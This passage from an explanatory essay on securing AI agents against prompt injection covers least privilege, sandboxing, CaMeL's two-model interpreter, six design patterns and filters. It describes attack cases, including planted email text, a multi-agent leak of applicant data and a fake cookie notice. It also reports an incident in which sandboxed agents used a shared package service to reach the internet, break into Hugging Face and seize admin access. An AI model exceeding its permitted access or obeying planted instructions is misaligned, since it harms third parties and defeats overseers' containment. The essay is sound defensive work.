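The paper recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security outside it. The oldest way to do this is least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. David C relays a version for agents from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes information from someone should have its privileges reduced to that person's.

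An office agent could apply the rule like this:

1. The user asks for a summary of the day's email.
2. Before the model opens a message from outside the company, the surrounding program removes every tool that the sender couldn't use, such as the ones that open the salary spreadsheet or send mail in the user's name.
3. The model reads the message and writes the summary. Planted text can make the summary wrong, but there is no tool for it to misuse.
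4. For the next task, the program restores the tools and starts a new prompt that contains neither the message nor the summary.

The rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the planted text. It also limits accidents. If the access token that PocketOS's agent found had worked only in the staging environment, Railway would have rejected the request to delete the live data, even if nobody had foreseen the agent's mistake.

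The drawback is that many useful tasks require an agent to read a stranger's text and act with the user's authority. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender requested. The assistant has to read the sender's message, search the user's mail and send a reply, which a strict version of the rule forbids.

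### Limits on effects

A sandbox applies least privilege to everything a program can reach. When a program inside it tries to open a file or connect to another computer, the operating system or other software outside the program's control checks the attempt against a policy and allows or blocks it. This check happens after the shell has rewritten the command, so an attacker can't exploit a difference between the text a filter reads and the command the shell runs.

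A sandbox solves the problem that Chen and Lin studied if it doesn't contain the ".env" file with the passwords. Every command that the denylists missed will then fail to read the passwords, as will any program that the agent writes for itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also judge that an agent that writes Python programs to analyse a company's data would be no less useful if those programs ran in a sandbox.

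A sandbox works only if its boundary is configured correctly, though. In three of the incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during security exercises, the configuration error was in a test environment run by another company, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

A shared service caused another failure, which came to light in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents in separate sandboxes, with some of the models' own safeguards turned off. The sandboxes restricted direct internet connections but let the agents use a service that supplied software packages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that this service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf and stored data that agents in other sandboxes could read. The agents used it to communicate with one another and to reach the internet. No outside attacker directed them,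 but while pursuing their assigned tasks they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

Trusted software outside the sandbox can also act on files the agent writes. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes findings by Pillar Security about Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and two Google tools. In each case, the agent stayed inside the sandbox and wrote a file in the project folder, as it was allowed to, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file. The policy covered what the agent could reach but not which other programs would use its files.

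*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the OpenAI incident shows that the boundary was incomplete, not that containment can't work. This is fair, although people could defend a denylist in much the same way after each new gap. The difference is that data can leave a sandbox by a limited number of routes, most of which an engineer can remove, whereas there is no limit to the ways of wording a request. But somebody still has to find every route, including the indirect ones through shared services and files, while a capable agent may be looking for them too.

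### A plan that strangers can't change

A sandbox also can't prevent every leak, even when it works perfectly. If it lets the agent send email, planted text can get the agent to put confidential data in a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. Preventing this requires software that tracks where each piece of data came from and where it is going.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the steps one at a time. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example in which a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

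1. The planning model receives only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts an address from it and sends a reminder to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the email. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter requires the answer to have the form of an email address.
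4. The interpreter records that this address came from an email, which a stranger may have written.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter consults a policy that the user has set. If the address is a trusted one, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the user has to approve it.

Suppose the email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the whole inbox. The text may well change the second model's output, but that model has no tools, and the program contains no step that forwards anything. The program's steps are fixed before the email is read, just as the structure of a parameterised query is fixed before user input is added.

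The hidden text could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw in a similar two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, and they added steps 4 and 5 to fix it. The record of where the address came from is a little like Hardy's capabilities, because it lets the interpreter distinguish the user's choices from a stranger's.

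### What the fixed plan costs

CaMeL's planning model has to decide what to do with a tool's result before the result exists, so the agent can't change course after an unexpected answer, as an ordinary agent can, unless its program provides for it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialists. Putting CaMeL around every agent lowered the share of tasks solved by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Developers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because the plans would often have failed without it.

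Peters-Gill and colleagues then measured how often planted instructions succeeded, testing each model on 949 combinations of tasks and attacks. The last column shows results for an extended version of CaMeL.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL around each agent | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
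| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's main guarantee follows from its design, so it holds even for attacks that nobody has tried. The table tests only a fixed set of attacks, and with GPT-5.5 it shows a large loss of usefulness and no security benefit. How much the guarantee is worth depends on the harm one successful attack could do. An eighth of an agent's usefulness is a lot to give up for a safer restaurant booking, but a bank might gladly accept that loss.

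The few successes in the middle column exposed a gap in the protection between agents. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues used three agents, all running CaMeL, and asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants. A second agent fetched the records from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinator treated the records as untrusted data, but then pasted the summary into a request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it obeyed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

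Website programmers made the same mistake when they pasted a surname into a command, and the fix is much the same. In the extended version, one agent passes another its instructions and its data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. This lowered usefulness by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

### Agents that work from the screen

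Agents that use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to plan for, because so much can appear on a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote programs with many branches to cover cases such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. These programs averaged 213 lines, about four times as long as the ones CaMeL needed for a standard set of office tasks.

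In the reported tests, this design kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The tests used 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, and a task counted as solved if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt, the protected agent solved 28%. A user who can't tell which of five attempts succeeded will get a result closer to 28%, although both figures should rise as models get better at planning.

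The protection was also less complete. A click may close a notice or open a malicious site, so the interpreter can't apply a policy such as "send only to trusted addresses". Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click on it. The agent was still following its plan, which included dismissing cookie notices. They tried two extra checks, one that compared the screenshot with the page's code and another that used a different model, but attacks got past both.

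### Six simpler designs

Most developers don't need an agent that can do everything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues ask which useful agents can resist prompt injection today. Their starting principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What remains |
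|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Requests that the developer didn't foresee fail |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Planted text can change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Planted text can get its own document misclassified |
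| Dual LLM | The planning model refers to untrusted text only by a label, and a model without tools reads it | The second model can return false or altered text |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Planted text can still alter the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has turned it into, say, a database query | The first step still reads the prompt |

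The last design guards against the user. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount, the system converts the request into a search for current offers and removes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

In one of their case studies, which is close to the folder task, a user asks an agent to sort a downloads folder into categories. With a full command line, the model could do the job, but instructions hidden in any file could then make it run almost anything. It is safer if the model commits in advance to two commands, one for finding files and another for moving them, but planted text can still redirect private files to a shared drive.

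Map-reduce fits better. The program gives each file to a separate model, which must answer with one of, say, eight categories. The program then moves the file based on that answer. Instructions planted in a file can at most get that file put in the wrong place. The drawback is that each model gets only one file, so the agent may not connect a letter and a spreadsheet that belong to the same project.

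The program's check on the answer is itself a filter, and it works very well because only eight answers are acceptable and none of them is dangerous.

### Somebody has to write the policy

All of these designs depend on rules about what the agent may do. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs because its purpose is fixed, but an agent's purpose changes with every request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls writing such rules an open research problem, because people state them in phrases such as "do not share sensitive data", which software can't enforce until somebody decides what counts as sensitive. A language model could write the policy for each task, but then the security of the whole system would depend on a model's guess.

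Writing rules by hand takes work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested enforced limits in four simulated settings, and each needed its own action categories, restrictions on combining actions, and keywords for interpreting what the user wanted. The limits reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points, even with a simulated person approving actions when the rules required approval. A real person would sometimes be slow or absent, and might approve actions they shouldn't, as most of the professional testers did in Anthropic's experiment. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, has similar worries about CaMeL and says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

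Tracking data is also difficult because, when a model reads a public web page and a private memo together, nobody can tell which of them a given sentence in its answer came from. The software has to treat the whole answer as both private and untrusted. After a few such steps, nearly everything carries every label, and the agent can do very little without asking for permission. Security engineers allow exceptions, such as releasing one particular figure from a private file, but somebody has to decide on each exception and could get it wrong.

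The alternative has drawbacks too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reviews eleven attacks on real products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. In all eleven, information went somewhere it shouldn't have, and in at least six the agent had more access than it needed. It is easier to name the broken principle after an attack than to build a product that follows it, but several of the remedies were ordinary. For example, an early flaw in Claude Code let attackers use planted text to make the agent send out passwords through a network-testing command that ran without approval. A sandbox that blocked outside connections would have stopped that, whichever command the agent used.

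### Where filters still belong

A sandbox can't stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison, because the harm comes from a person reading the answer. Classifiers and the model's own training remain the main defences against such jailbreaks. Structural limits help when the agent's own actions cause the harm, but they leave gaps that a filter can partly cover. For example, the fake cookie notice was within the plan, so only a check of what was on the screen could have caught it.

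Filters also catch accidents, such as an agent's request to erase the C drive, and they slow down attackers who adapt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker then has to deceive both the agent and the filter. David C makes a similar case for marking outside text as data, and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also wants developers to log what the model reads and writes and which tools it calls, so that failed attempts can reveal an attack. A filter that is too unreliable to use for blocking can still help developers notice one.

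Some products already combine the two approaches. Claude Code, for example, adds an optional sandbox, enforced by the operating system, to its permission rules and classifier. The harm from the classifier's mistakes depends heavily on the sandbox. Suppose strangers plant instructions in 200 documents over a year and a filter misses 5% of them. Each of those ten misses could expose the whole mailbox if the agent can read all the user's mail and send messages anywhere, but would only misfile one document if all the agent can do is choose among eight folders.
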